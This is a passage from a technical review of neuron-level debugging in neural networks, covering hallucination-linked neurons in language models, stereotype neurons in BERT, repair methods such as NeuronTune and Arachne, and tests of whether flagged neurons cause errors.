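A third difference is that the retest counted refusals as wrong answers, both in selecting neurons and in measuring accuracy. Some of its neurons may therefore mark refusals instead of false statements. And if the neurons do encourage the model to answer, removing them should make it decline more often. It would then lose some lucky guesses along with some hallucinations, so accuracy and the number of false statements could both fall. The other half of the table is evidence against this explanation, because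 doubling the neurons should have produced more guesses and perhaps a few more right answers, but accuracy fell slightly in both models.

Finally, the retest gave each response a single label, so it didn't use the other tokens as negative examples. It would have been less likely than the original to select neurons that are active whenever the model gives an answer. The two studies may therefore have intervened on different kinds of neurons. They also measured different outcomes, since the original's main results concern compliance.

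Selecting only positive weights and counting refusals separately would take little extra work and show which of these differences matters. Two other studies give partial evidence.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, also selected neurons with weights of either sign. They set the top neurons to zero in three models and tested 200 questions in each of six domains. The error rate changed by 0.19 percentage points, opposite to the expected direction and well within chance. Tripling the neurons' activations had no larger effect.

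Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, got a more encouraging result with positive weights only. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, which has 1.77 million feed-forward neurons, to produce academic references from memory, and searched separately for neurons linked to errors in titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (publication identifiers). To make the selection more stable, they combined L1 and L2 penalties, repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data, and kept neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field.

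| Field | Unchanged model | Its flagged neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by about six points, but years and venues got worse. Each figure comes from about 100 references, so six points is about six references. The comparison with random neurons is also hard to interpret. Removing at most 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16 points, while Vaddi and Vaddi found that removing random neurons changed almost nothing. After a drop that large, removing the flagged neurons would have looked better than removing random ones even if it had no effect.

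Even if removing the selected neurons has a larger effect than removing random ones, that doesn't show that they mark wrong answers. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 200 sparse-autoencoder features instead of single neurons. This had a much larger effect than removing 200 random features, but on questions about well-known subjects, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to none.

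### How many neurons carry the signal?

The retest's checks suggest that information about errors is spread over many neurons. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured this in the hidden state, the list of about 4,000 numbers that each layer passes to the next. They gave three models ready-made right and wrong answers. A classifier that used the whole list reached an AUROC of 0.952, and one that used 200 selected dimensions kept 98.3% of that. Even 100 dimensions chosen at random reached 0.840. When they repeated the selection on different parts of the data, the top-20 lists had only four dimensions in common.

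Random dimensions can do this well because small differences add up. If a dimension's value differs between right and wrong answers by only 0.14 standard deviations, its AUROC is 0.54, which is close to chance. A hundred independent dimensions like it would together reach about 0.84, even though no single one usefully marks wrong answers. Removing a few would barely change the combined AUROC.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden state distinguishes wrong answers supplied by someone else, but it may not distinguish the model's own mistakes in the same way.

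*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied models' own answers to medical questions, using neurons at the last token before the answer. The best selected neurons beat random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and there was no difference by about 300 neurons. For BioMistral, a medical model, a classifier using 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier and 0.769 for one that used the whole layer.

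These scores seem to pool four datasets with very different error rates, which creates the same problem as pooling easy and hard classes. PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, was wrong on 75% of questions from one dataset and 7% from another. A detector that used only the error rate of each question's dataset would score about 0.76. The actual classifier scored 0.767, but only about 0.6 within the two sets of exam questions. Almost any few hundred neurons could probably distinguish an exam question from a question about a research abstract, so for this model the success of random neurons may be only weak evidence about hallucination. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence, because its classifier scored 0.863, while recognising the dataset alone would give about 0.67.

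Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to steer the models by changing activations in a single layer. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, the effects of targeted changes never differed significantly from those of the controls after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 hallucinations, but the larger ones showed no advantage either.

It is also unclear whether the same neurons mark wrong answers in different subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities, in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons. Their classifiers transferred less well than those in the retest or in Gao and colleagues' study, but both of those were tested across sets of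 short factual questions, which have more in common than these domains do.

Some of the failures may have a simpler explanation. Several of the six tasks have only a few possible answers, such as "yes" or "no" for whether code is vulnerable. If a model's mistakes on one task are mostly false alarms, a classifier can predict them by detecting that the model is about to answer "yes". The same classifier would do worse than guessing on a task where the model wrongly answers "no". Vaddi and Vaddi found that a classifier trained on code did worse than guessing on moral judgement, scoring 0.210, and they interpret this as evidence that errors in the two domains have opposing mechanisms. Comparing right and wrong predictions separately among "yes" answers and "no" answers would test the simpler explanation.

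### Neurons for stereotypes

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for neurons behind social bias instead of factual errors. They worked with BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. From an existing collection of stereotyped sentences they extracted 1,018 associations, such as "young people lack work ethic". They had GPT-4o mini write ten sentences for each, with the group left blank for BERT to fill in, as in "[MASK] are often accused of lacking work ethic".

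They looked for the responsible neurons using integrated gradients, a technique that raises activations step by step from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each neuron's increase changes the probability of the missing word. Across four versions of BERT, it selected an average of 1.3 to 2.5 neurons per association, compared with 5 to 88 when ranking neurons by activation alone. Different associations shared an average of 0.08 to 0.34 neurons under integrated gradients, compared with 5 to 37 under the activation ranking.

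Voria and colleagues conclude that BERT stores stereotypes in small, specific groups of neurons. The low neuron counts show that a neuron can be active without influencing the answer, but they also depend on the cut-off, which is relative to the other neurons' scores. If one neuron has an unusually high score, few others will pass the cut-off, even if hundreds of weaker ones together influence the answer more.

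The search also has no comparison set, so a neuron that helps BERT produce the words "young people" in any sentence would score highly, even if it has nothing to do with work ethic. The original collection pairs each stereotyped sentence with one about a different group. Those second sentences would have made a natural comparison, but Voria and colleagues used only the stereotyped ones.

They then set the flagged neurons to zero, about 13 to 18 for each of nine kinds of bias. The models became less confident in the stereotyped word, as measured by perplexity, which rises as the probability of a word falls. The reported increase ratio was between 1.71 and 2.34 for the four models. Some increase was almost inevitable, because the method had picked the neurons that contributed most to that word's probability. The comparison with control sentences matters more. Their ratio was between 1.30 and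 2.03, and in the model with the largest effect the two ratios were close, at 2.34 and 2.03. The controls were stereotypes of other kinds, so they don't show what happened to ordinary text. Voria and colleagues also report no comparison with random neurons.

The side effects depended on the model. In versions of BERT that had further training on a specific task, removing the neurons did not change accuracy at detecting sentiment, tone or incivility. In the version without such training, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points on sentiment and 40 on tone. That version had presumably never learned these tasks, so the drops may mean little. We also can't tell from a lower probability for "young people" which word replaced it, and the model may have moved the stereotype to another group.

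## Does changing the flagged neurons repair the model?

Setting a flagged neuron to zero is the quickest repair, and it works on the misclassified gull from the introduction. Without the foliage neuron, the waterbird logit rises from 0.5 to 2.0 and the landbird logit falls from 2.0 to −1.0, so the network gives the right answer. But the same neuron supports the right answer for every landbird in a forest, so zeroing it removes that support. In a network with many classes, the damage can affect more of them, because every class has a weight for every neuron, as Ju and colleagues point out.

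Other repairs are meant to limit this damage. A developer can remove the neuron and retrain the decision layer without it, reduce the neuron's influence on only one class, or search for new values for a few of the network's weights.

### Retraining without the flagged neurons

NeuronTune scores each neuron by subtracting its median activation on a class's correctly classified examples from its median on the misclassified ones, and flags neurons with positive scores. Zheng and colleagues set these neurons to zero and retrain the decision layer on the original training images, sampling each class equally often. They alternate between flagging and retraining, and keep the version of the network whose scores have the largest sum of absolute values. The method requires class labels but not group labels, which record the background or other spurious feature of each example.

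They tested the method on four image datasets and two text datasets, but reported worst-group accuracy only for Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is negation. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

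| | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| BAM | No | 89.1 (91.4) | 80.1 (88.4) | 70.8 (80.3) | 79.3 (88.3) |
| NeuronTune | No | 92.2 (94.4) | 83.1 (92.0) | 72.1 (81.1) | 82.4 (89.2) |
| AFR | Yes | 90.4 (94.2) | 82.0 (91.3) | 73.4 (81.4) | 68.7 (89.8) |
| DFR | Yes | 92.4 (94.9) | 87.0 (92.6) | 70.8 (81.7) | 81.8 (87.5) |

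BAM gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong. AFR and DFR retrain only the decision layer. AFR weights each example according to its loss, while DFR uses data balanced across groups.

NeuronTune had higher worst-group accuracy than BAM on all four datasets, AFR on three and DFR on two. AFR depends heavily on group labels for choosing its settings. When Zheng and colleagues chose the settings by worst-class accuracy instead, AFR fell from 82.0% to 68.7% on CelebA, while NeuronTune scored 83.0%.

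Average accuracy falls as accuracy on the worst group rises. In CelebA, the worst group is presumably blond men, who make up only 180 of the 19,962 test images. Raising accuracy on this group from 47.2% to 83.1% corrects about 65 predictions. Average accuracy drops from 95.6% to 92.0%, which means about 720 more errors overall if the average counts every image equally.

Weakening the flagged neurons instead of removing them doesn't work. In a version that used half the validation images for flagging and the other half for retraining, removal gave 87.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Multiplying the activations by 0.2 gave 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% from leaving them unchanged. This makes sense because retraining can multiply a neuron's weight by five, restoring its full contribution.

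### Reducing a neuron's influence on one class

Ju and colleagues compare the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to class $i$ with the probability $p_i'$ that it would give if the neuron's activation were zero. They then retrain the decision layer on the original training data with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}+\lambda\left|\frac{p_i}{p_i'}-o\right|$$

The constant $o$ is the desired ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the neuron does not change the class's probability. For the gull, the foliage neuron raises the probability of "landbird" from about 5% to 82%, a ratio of about 17. If retraining changed both of the neuron's weights to 0.5, the ratio would be 1 and the logits would be 2.75 for waterbird and −0.25 for landbird. With two classes, equal weights have the same effect as removing the neuron. With many classes, the penalty applies only to the class being repaired, so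 the neuron can still affect the others.

On Waterbirds, Ju and colleagues edited six neurons, which people had chosen after looking at visualisations of 30 of the 2,048.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.7% | 66.0% |
| NeuroInspect | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| NeuroInspect with checkpoint selection | 90.7% | 72.4% |
| JTT | 86.8% | 71.5% |
| DISC | 89.8% | 83.6% |

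The edit alone raised worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 15 of the 642 test images if the worst group is waterbirds on land. Choosing the checkpoint (saved version of the network) with the best accuracy on its worst class added another 4 points. Ju and colleagues don't report how choosing a checkpoint this way would affect the unedited network, so we can't attribute the full 6.4-point gain to editing the neurons. DISC did much better, but it uses an extra collection of concept images. NeuroInspect may have improved accuracy only a little because many neurons besides those six respond to backgrounds.

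These figures are comparable only within one study. JTT, which retrains with more weight on the examples the first network got wrong, reached 71.5% here but 86.7% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, which used group labels to help choose its settings.

The edit had a larger effect on the worst class in two datasets with about a hundred classes each. For each dataset, people chose three neurons from the top 30. On Flowers102, accuracy on the worst class rose from 33.3% to 58.3%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Giving the class more weight in ordinary training didn't improve its accuracy. But the class may have very few test images, since these percentages would fit an increase from 4 to 7 correct images out of 12.

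Food101 has 250 test images per class, so its results are more reliable. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 43.2% to 58.0%, or 37 more images classified correctly. Average accuracy fell from 82.65% to 82.20%, so the model classified about 150 fewer images correctly across the other 100 classes. Class weighting, which doesn't require examining neurons, raised accuracy on the worst class to 53.6% and slightly improved the average.

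Ju and colleagues tried to automate the choice with a score for how relevant each neuron's feature is to the class. The score agreed with people's choices on the flowers and food, but failed on Waterbirds because water really is relevant to waterbirds. They didn't edit randomly chosen neurons, or other neurons from the top 30, for comparison.

In another experiment, they planted biases as Abid and colleagues had done. For example, they trained a network on images where dogs appeared only with chairs, then tested it on dogs without chairs. Across five such cases, the edit raised accuracy by an average of 12 points, while a simpler penalty on the neuron's contribution to the class left it almost unchanged. The comparison supports their way of reducing a neuron's influence, but a test with only dogs can't show whether the network has started to predict "dog" too often.

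### Searching for new weights

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, treat repair as a search problem. Their method, Arachne, works in two stages:

1. For each weight in the decision layer, calculate how sensitive the loss on the errors is to it, and how much it contributes to the output (activation times weight). Take the most sensitive weights and keep those that no other weight beats on both measures.
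2. Try new values for these weights. The search starts with 100 candidate sets of values and repeatedly moves each one towards the best set it has found and the best that any candidate has found.

The second stage scores each set of values by

$$\frac{N_{\text{patched}}+1}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}+1}+\frac{N_{\text{intact}}+1}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+1}$$

Here $N_{\text{patched}}$ is the number of errors that the new values correct, and $N_{\text{intact}}$ is the number of correct predictions, out of a sample of 200, that stay correct. The two losses reward progress that hasn't yet changed any answer.

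Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on networks they had deliberately undertrained. In each run they gave Arachne five examples of the most common mistake, such as cats classified as dogs in CIFAR-10. They also retrained the network on the same five images. The table gives average counts for 10,000 test images.

| | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Arachne | 106 | 98 |
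| CIFAR-10, retraining | 549 | 452 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Arachne | 67 | 89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, retraining | 141 | 122 |

Arachne broke fewer correct predictions, but mainly because it changed less. On CIFAR-10 it corrected predictions for about 90 cat images and broke them for about 51 dog images, so it seems to have made the network more likely to answer "cat" rather than better at telling cats from dogs. Sohn and colleagues describe Arachne as a temporary patch that trades one kind of behaviour for another until the network can be properly retrained.

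The side effects of such patches accumulate. In a fully trained CIFAR-10 network, Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 errors one after another and succeeded with 15. None of the successful repairs broke any of its 200 protected predictions, but accuracy on 5,000 separate images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, which is about 115 more errors. Protecting 200 predictions evidently does little to prevent new errors on other images.

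In *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) try to limit this damage by using the network's training history. NeuRecover compares the network with its state one training round earlier to find images that it used to classify correctly but now gets wrong, and images that it has learned to classify correctly. It then selects weights that changed a lot between the two rounds and strongly affect the first group of images but not the second. It searches for new values for these weights much as Arachne does, while protecting the correct predictions with the highest loss, which are the easiest to break.

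The table shows approximate results for one network, a VGG16 with 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first pair of columns shows attempts to correct errors of any kind, and the second shows attempts to stop the network mistaking cats for dogs. The last column counts broken predictions in all classes.

| | Errors corrected, of 1,912 | Correct predictions broken | Misclassified cats corrected, of 339 | Correct predictions broken |
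|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 320 | 330 | 16 | 40 |
| Arachne | 209 | 308 | 113 | 301 |
| Retraining | 692 | 409 | 59 | 400 |

Retraining from the start with extra images, including the errors, was clearly best for general repair. It raised overall accuracy in all nine combinations of network and dataset, while NeuRecover did so in only two. With the cats, NeuRecover broke very few predictions but also corrected less than 5% of the errors it was meant to fix. In its most extreme case, a VGG19 trained on pictures of clothes, Arachne corrected 70% of the misclassified shirts but broke 16% of all the network's correct predictions.

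Tokui and colleagues argue that a cautious repair can still be the better choice when failures are dangerous, because engineers have to examine every new failure. Retraining tends to correct predictions for some images of a class while introducing errors on others, so engineers have to repeat this work even if accuracy improves.

Tests in the NeuRecover paper suggest that the choice of weights was not the main reason the method broke so few correct predictions. The largest effect came from a change to the formula that scores candidate repairs. Arachne counts corrected errors and preserved correct predictions, so with 1,000 errors and 200 protected predictions, correcting 300 errors can outweigh breaking all 200. NeuRecover uses the share of each group instead. For the VGG16 in the table, switching back to counts raised the share of broken predictions from 4% to 19%. Using the training history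 helped less consistently. Excluding weights that had helped the network learn improved accuracy in seven of nine cases, but requiring a large change in the weight did so in only five.

### What replaces a removed feature?

Removing a feature can leave a network with too little information or lead it to rely on a substitute. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, studied both problems in models that predict a class from a list of concepts. Six people marked the concepts they considered irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" for recognising birds. The researchers removed these concepts and compared ordinary retraining with their own method, CBDebug.

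CBDebug uses the removed concepts to decide which training images matter most:

1. Measure how strongly each removed concept is present in every training image.
2. Shuffle the class labels to break their link with these concepts, and train a classifier to tell real pairings of class and concepts from shuffled ones. Images with unusual pairings look more like the shuffled data and get more weight. In one run, waterbirds on land had an average weight of 7.1 and waterbirds on water 0.6.
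3. Mix pictures of the removed concepts into images with low weights, so that the concepts say less about the class.
4. Retrain on the result.

The experiments tested two kinds of model: PIP-Net, whose concepts are image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words. The MetaShift dataset contains images of cats and dogs, with indoor or outdoor settings as the spurious feature. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

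| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 concepts and Post-hoc CBM only about 10 to 30, so removing a few leaves Post-hoc CBM with few others. When a language model rather than people chose the concepts, removal lowered Post-hoc CBM's average accuracy on CelebA from 76.2% to 19.9%.

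After ordinary retraining without the concepts "beach", "harbor", "lake" and "forest", Post-hoc CBM began to rely on "water" and "bamboo", so the bias returned in another form. After CBDebug, the model's five most important concepts for each class all described birds. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 51.9% has a standard deviation of 16.2 points. Reweighting without the mixed images reached 55.6%, so step 3 may not be necessary for this model.

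NeuronTune also retrains on biased data, but the bias doesn't seem to return to the same extent. One likely reason is that NeuronTune flags any neuron with a positive score and repeats the flagging during retraining. A person who removes only the concepts a model currently uses can easily leave a substitute behind.

### Does it matter which neurons change?

NeuronTune combines removing neurons with class-balanced retraining, which can reduce bias on its own. Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects, and also tried flagging neurons using the training data instead of the validation data. They compared the results by worst-group accuracy.

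| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Balanced retraining, all neurons kept | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Balanced retraining, neurons flagged on validation data removed | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Balanced retraining, neurons flagged on training data removed | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |

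Balancing the classes accounted for nearly all of the improvement on CivilComments and about half on Waterbirds. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the improvement came mainly from removing neurons.

The last row suggests that the choice of neurons matters too. A network makes few errors on images it has memorised, so flagging on the training data should produce a worse list. Removing the neurons on that list gave worse results than removing none on three of the four datasets, although results for the two text datasets varied widely between runs. The comparison isn't clean, because the lists may differ in length and the same data was also used to choose the final version of the network.

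A cleaner test would remove an equal number of random neurons before the same retraining, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one. They also don't say how many neurons they removed. The number could be large, since a threshold of zero will flag many neurons by chance. If so, some of the benefit might come from having a smaller decision layer, regardless of which neurons were removed.

Searching for neurons seems largely unnecessary when group labels are available. Using half the validation set for retraining, NeuronTune reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 87.3% on CelebA. DFR, which retrains on the same amount of data but balances the groups and keeps every neuron, reached 92.4% and 87.0%. Flagging neurons therefore mainly helps developers who don't know which groups to balance.

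Some studies include random controls, but these vary in strength. Sohn and colleagues found that Arachne repaired a single error in 20 to 63% of attempts, depending on the dataset, and that changing random weights never worked. But the random method changed only one weight in this test, because it changes as many weights as there are errors. The decision layer of their CIFAR-10 network has about 41,000 weights, so changing one at random will rarely affect the answer much.

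Ishimoto and colleagues, testing RepTran, and Vitry and colleagues, testing their concepts, used fairer random controls that changed the same number of weights or concepts as the method did. Changing the weights RepTran selected still repaired far more errors than changing random ones. Removing the concepts that Vitry and colleagues flagged helped the worst group on Waterbirds, while removing random concepts did not.

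## Does a flagged neuron cause the error or only accompany it?

A repair can correct errors by changing neurons that didn't cause them. Showing that a flagged neuron causes an error therefore requires ruling out the other reasons it might be active.

### Four explanations for the same activation

A neuron may be much more active on the waterbirds that a network misclassifies than on those it classifies correctly. This difference has at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

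| Explanation | What one would observe | What an intervention would show |
|---|---|---|
| It drives the error | It pushes the scores towards the wrong class | Lowering it to its normal value corrects errors, and raising it on similar correct images produces them |
| It registers that the image is hard | It is just as active on hard images that the network gets right | Changing it moves the scores towards neither class |
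| It moves with another neuron that drives the error | Where only one of the two is active, errors follow the other neuron | Changing it does nothing while the other neuron stays fixed |
| It reacts to an earlier fault | An earlier neuron is already abnormal on the same images | Correcting the earlier neuron returns this one to normal, but not the reverse |

DICE, a tool from *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tests whether a neuron causes a fault by switching it on or off and measuring how much the network's discrimination between people changes. Switching on the most helpful neurons lowered discrimination by 4 to 55%, while switching on the most harmful ones raised it by 0.6 to 18.3%. The largest effects therefore came from neurons whose activity reduces bias, which a score that flags only overactive neurons would miss.

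In a language model, a signal can accompany errors without causing them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then judge its own answers. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but rejected only 32% of its wrong ones. A classifier using the model's hidden state at the line break after the answer predicted these judgements with an AUROC of 0.986, or 0.958 among wrong answers alone. This signal can't have caused the wrong answers, because the model computes it after the answer is complete.

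The signal still has a causal effect. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer and restored only this signal, the model regained its ability to detect errors. Removing the neurons behind such a signal could therefore make a model worse without removing the source of its mistakes. H-Neurons are active during the answer, so timing can't show whether this is true of them. But accuracy dropped when the neurons selected in the retest were removed, which would also fit this explanation.

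An image network has no such order in time, so a developer needs hard images that the network classifies correctly. If a neuron responds to blur, it should be as active on blurred waterbirds that the network recognises as on those it misses. If two neurons tend to be active together, the developer needs images that activate only one of them. For example, if one responds to green and the other to leaves, pictures of green walls and autumn forests would show which neuron is active when the network makes errors.

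A flagged neuron may be reacting to an earlier fault, and detecting this requires measuring how one neuron affects another. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set an earlier neuron to zero and measure how far a later neuron's activation falls. Suppose an early texture neuron responds to a gull's feathers as if they were leaves and activates the foliage neuron. Zeroing either neuron might correct the answer, but only zeroing the texture neuron changes the other one. The foliage neuron does push the network towards "landbird", but it does so because of the fault in the texture neuron.

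Two features of this method would hinder debugging. Kwon and colleagues count a rise in the later neuron's activation as zero, so they would miss an earlier neuron that normally suppresses the later one. They also drop a connection unless the two neurons share enough of their most activating images, because other links are hard to interpret. But a link between two unrelated things may be the fault that someone debugging the network is looking for.

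### When two neurons hide each other's effect

Suppose the wrong class leads by 1.0 and two neurons each add 0.8 to that lead. The rest of the network then favours the right class by 0.6.

| Neurons set to zero | Lead of the wrong class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Wrong |
| First only | 0.2 | Wrong |
| Second only | 0.2 | Wrong |
| Both | −0.6 | Right |

If either of two neurons is enough to keep the network's prediction wrong, a developer who removes one neuron at a time and counts the corrected errors would conclude that neither matters.

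Recording the lead as well as the answer would help here, because removing either neuron lowers the lead by 0.8. But that assumes the two neurons' effects are additive. If they were equally active and a neuron in the next layer passed on only the larger of their activations, removing either one would leave the lead unchanged at 1.0.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The 2,048 neurons in the second-last layer of a ResNet-50 form about 2.1 million pairs, and the number of possible sets doubles with every extra neuron, so Kwon and colleagues silence neurons one at a time. Removing all the flagged neurons together and then restoring them one by one can reveal redundancy with fewer tests than trying every combination. In both versions of the example, restoring either neuron brings the error back. This test finds neurons that are sufficient to produce the error, whereas single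 removals find those necessary for it.

Shapley values also account for redundancy, because they average a neuron's effect over every possible order of removing the neurons. They would attribute the error equally to the two neurons. Sun and colleagues approximate these values in a single backward pass, without removing any neurons.

Training can make a network's neurons redundant. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained small networks with dropout, which silences a random share of the neurons at each training step. The networks lost little training accuracy until more neurons were removed than dropout had silenced at each step. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on real labels. This fits the idea that a memorising network keeps just enough copies of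 its information to survive dropout.

By ablating two positions together in a language model, Kumaran and colleagues found that the last token of the answer and the line break after it carry the error signal redundantly. Many neurons in the H-Neurons retest also had close substitutes, so testing them one at a time would be unreliable.

### What ablation leaves open

Ablation usually replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average, but the neuron may never take that value on real images. If its activation is 0 on half the images and 2 on the rest, no image produces the average of 1. If its activation always lies between 3 and 5, it is never zero. Later layers have not learned to handle such values, so ablation can do damage that has little to do with the information the neuron carried.

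Morcos and colleagues found that holding neurons at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero, possibly because zero often means a feature is absent, while the average adds a little of the feature to every image. Copying the activation from a similar image that the network classified correctly would be safer, though even that value may not fit with the activations around it.

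Later layers can also compensate for the missing neuron. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 and adds 1.5 to the wrong class's lead. It also suppresses neuron B in the next layer, whose activation is $\max(0, 1-a)$, where $a$ is A's activation. Setting A to zero raises B from 0 to 1. If B then adds 1.5, the lead stays the same and A appears irrelevant. Holding B at zero during the ablation would reveal A's contribution.

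A large drop in accuracy after removing a neuron doesn't show that the neuron caused a particular error. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfall scenes by 50%. The network therefore needs this unit to recognise waterfalls, but the unit may or may not be responsible when the network mistakes a fountain for a waterfall. Testing this would require removing the unit on those fountain images and checking that the answer changes to "fountain", since it could change to another wrong answer. Removing the unit also lowered accuracy on fountains overall, so the unit may cause some errors in that class while preventing more.

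Ablating a neuron can also correct errors by accident, because some misclassified inputs are so close to the decision boundary that almost any change to the network could correct them. In the same study, removing a unit slightly improved accuracy on a few classes that had no meaningful connection to what the unit detected. A count of corrected errors therefore means little without the same count for comparable neurons, and DeepFault's validation reported neither count.

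### Do selective neurons matter more?

Researchers have argued about a closely related question, which is whether neurons that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Morcos and colleagues measured this selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on one class and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.8.

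"On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization" removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits, so selectivity barely predicted the increase. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing highly selective neurons tended to do less damage.

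*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units did more damage to the class they affected most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, more than half the units each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10% when removed. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units made almost no difference. Random units were a weak comparison, because the study had chosen the important units for the damage each one did. Its findings are compatible with the earlier study's, which concerned damage to overall accuracy rather than to individual classes.

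Redundancy may explain some of the remaining disagreement. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another reply, in which removing units one at a time supported Morcos and colleagues, but removing many together suggested that selectivity is mildly useful.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided ablation. They pointed out that it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. Instead, they trained networks with an extra term in the loss:

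$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}-\alpha\,\mu_{\text{SI}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{SI}}$ is the average selectivity of the neurons, and a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity. Reducing selectivity improved a ResNet-18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

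Networks can do well without selective neurons, but a network that has already learned them may still rely on them. Leavitt and Morcos studied average selectivity across a network, so their results can't show what any particular neuron does.

A suspiciousness score also measures selectivity, but for errors instead of a class, and there is no reason to assume that it predicts causal effects any better. One could test this by removing each neuron in turn, counting the errors that this corrects, and correlating the counts with the neurons' scores. Doing this separately for each class would avoid the problem with overall accuracy.

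*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025) rated ten neurons in a CLIP image model, with labels such as "fire", "sailboat" and "mushroom", using a measure called InterpScore. It is the average of four scores between 0 and 1: the neuron's selectivity, its causal effect, the stability of its activation on altered images, and how often people recognised the concept in the images. To measure causal effect, Bocini set the neuron's activation to zero, then to double its original value, and averaged how far the image's embedding moved.

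Selectivity was about 1.0 for all ten neurons, partly because Bocini chose highly selective ones. The causal score ranged from 0.084 for the mushroom neuron to 0.310 for one that responds to fashion models. Those scores correspond to moving the embedding by about 9% and 37% of its length, so equally selective neurons can differ fourfold in their effect.

Averaging the scores hides this difference. The mushroom neuron has the smallest causal effect of the ten, but its InterpScore of 0.507 is higher than the fashion neuron's 0.454. Bocini also reports a strong trade-off between causal effect and stability, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the scores listed for the ten neurons give a correlation of about 0.02. The main limitation for debugging is that a shift in the embedding can move the model towards the right answer, the wrong one or neither.

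### Does a successful edit show where a fault lies?

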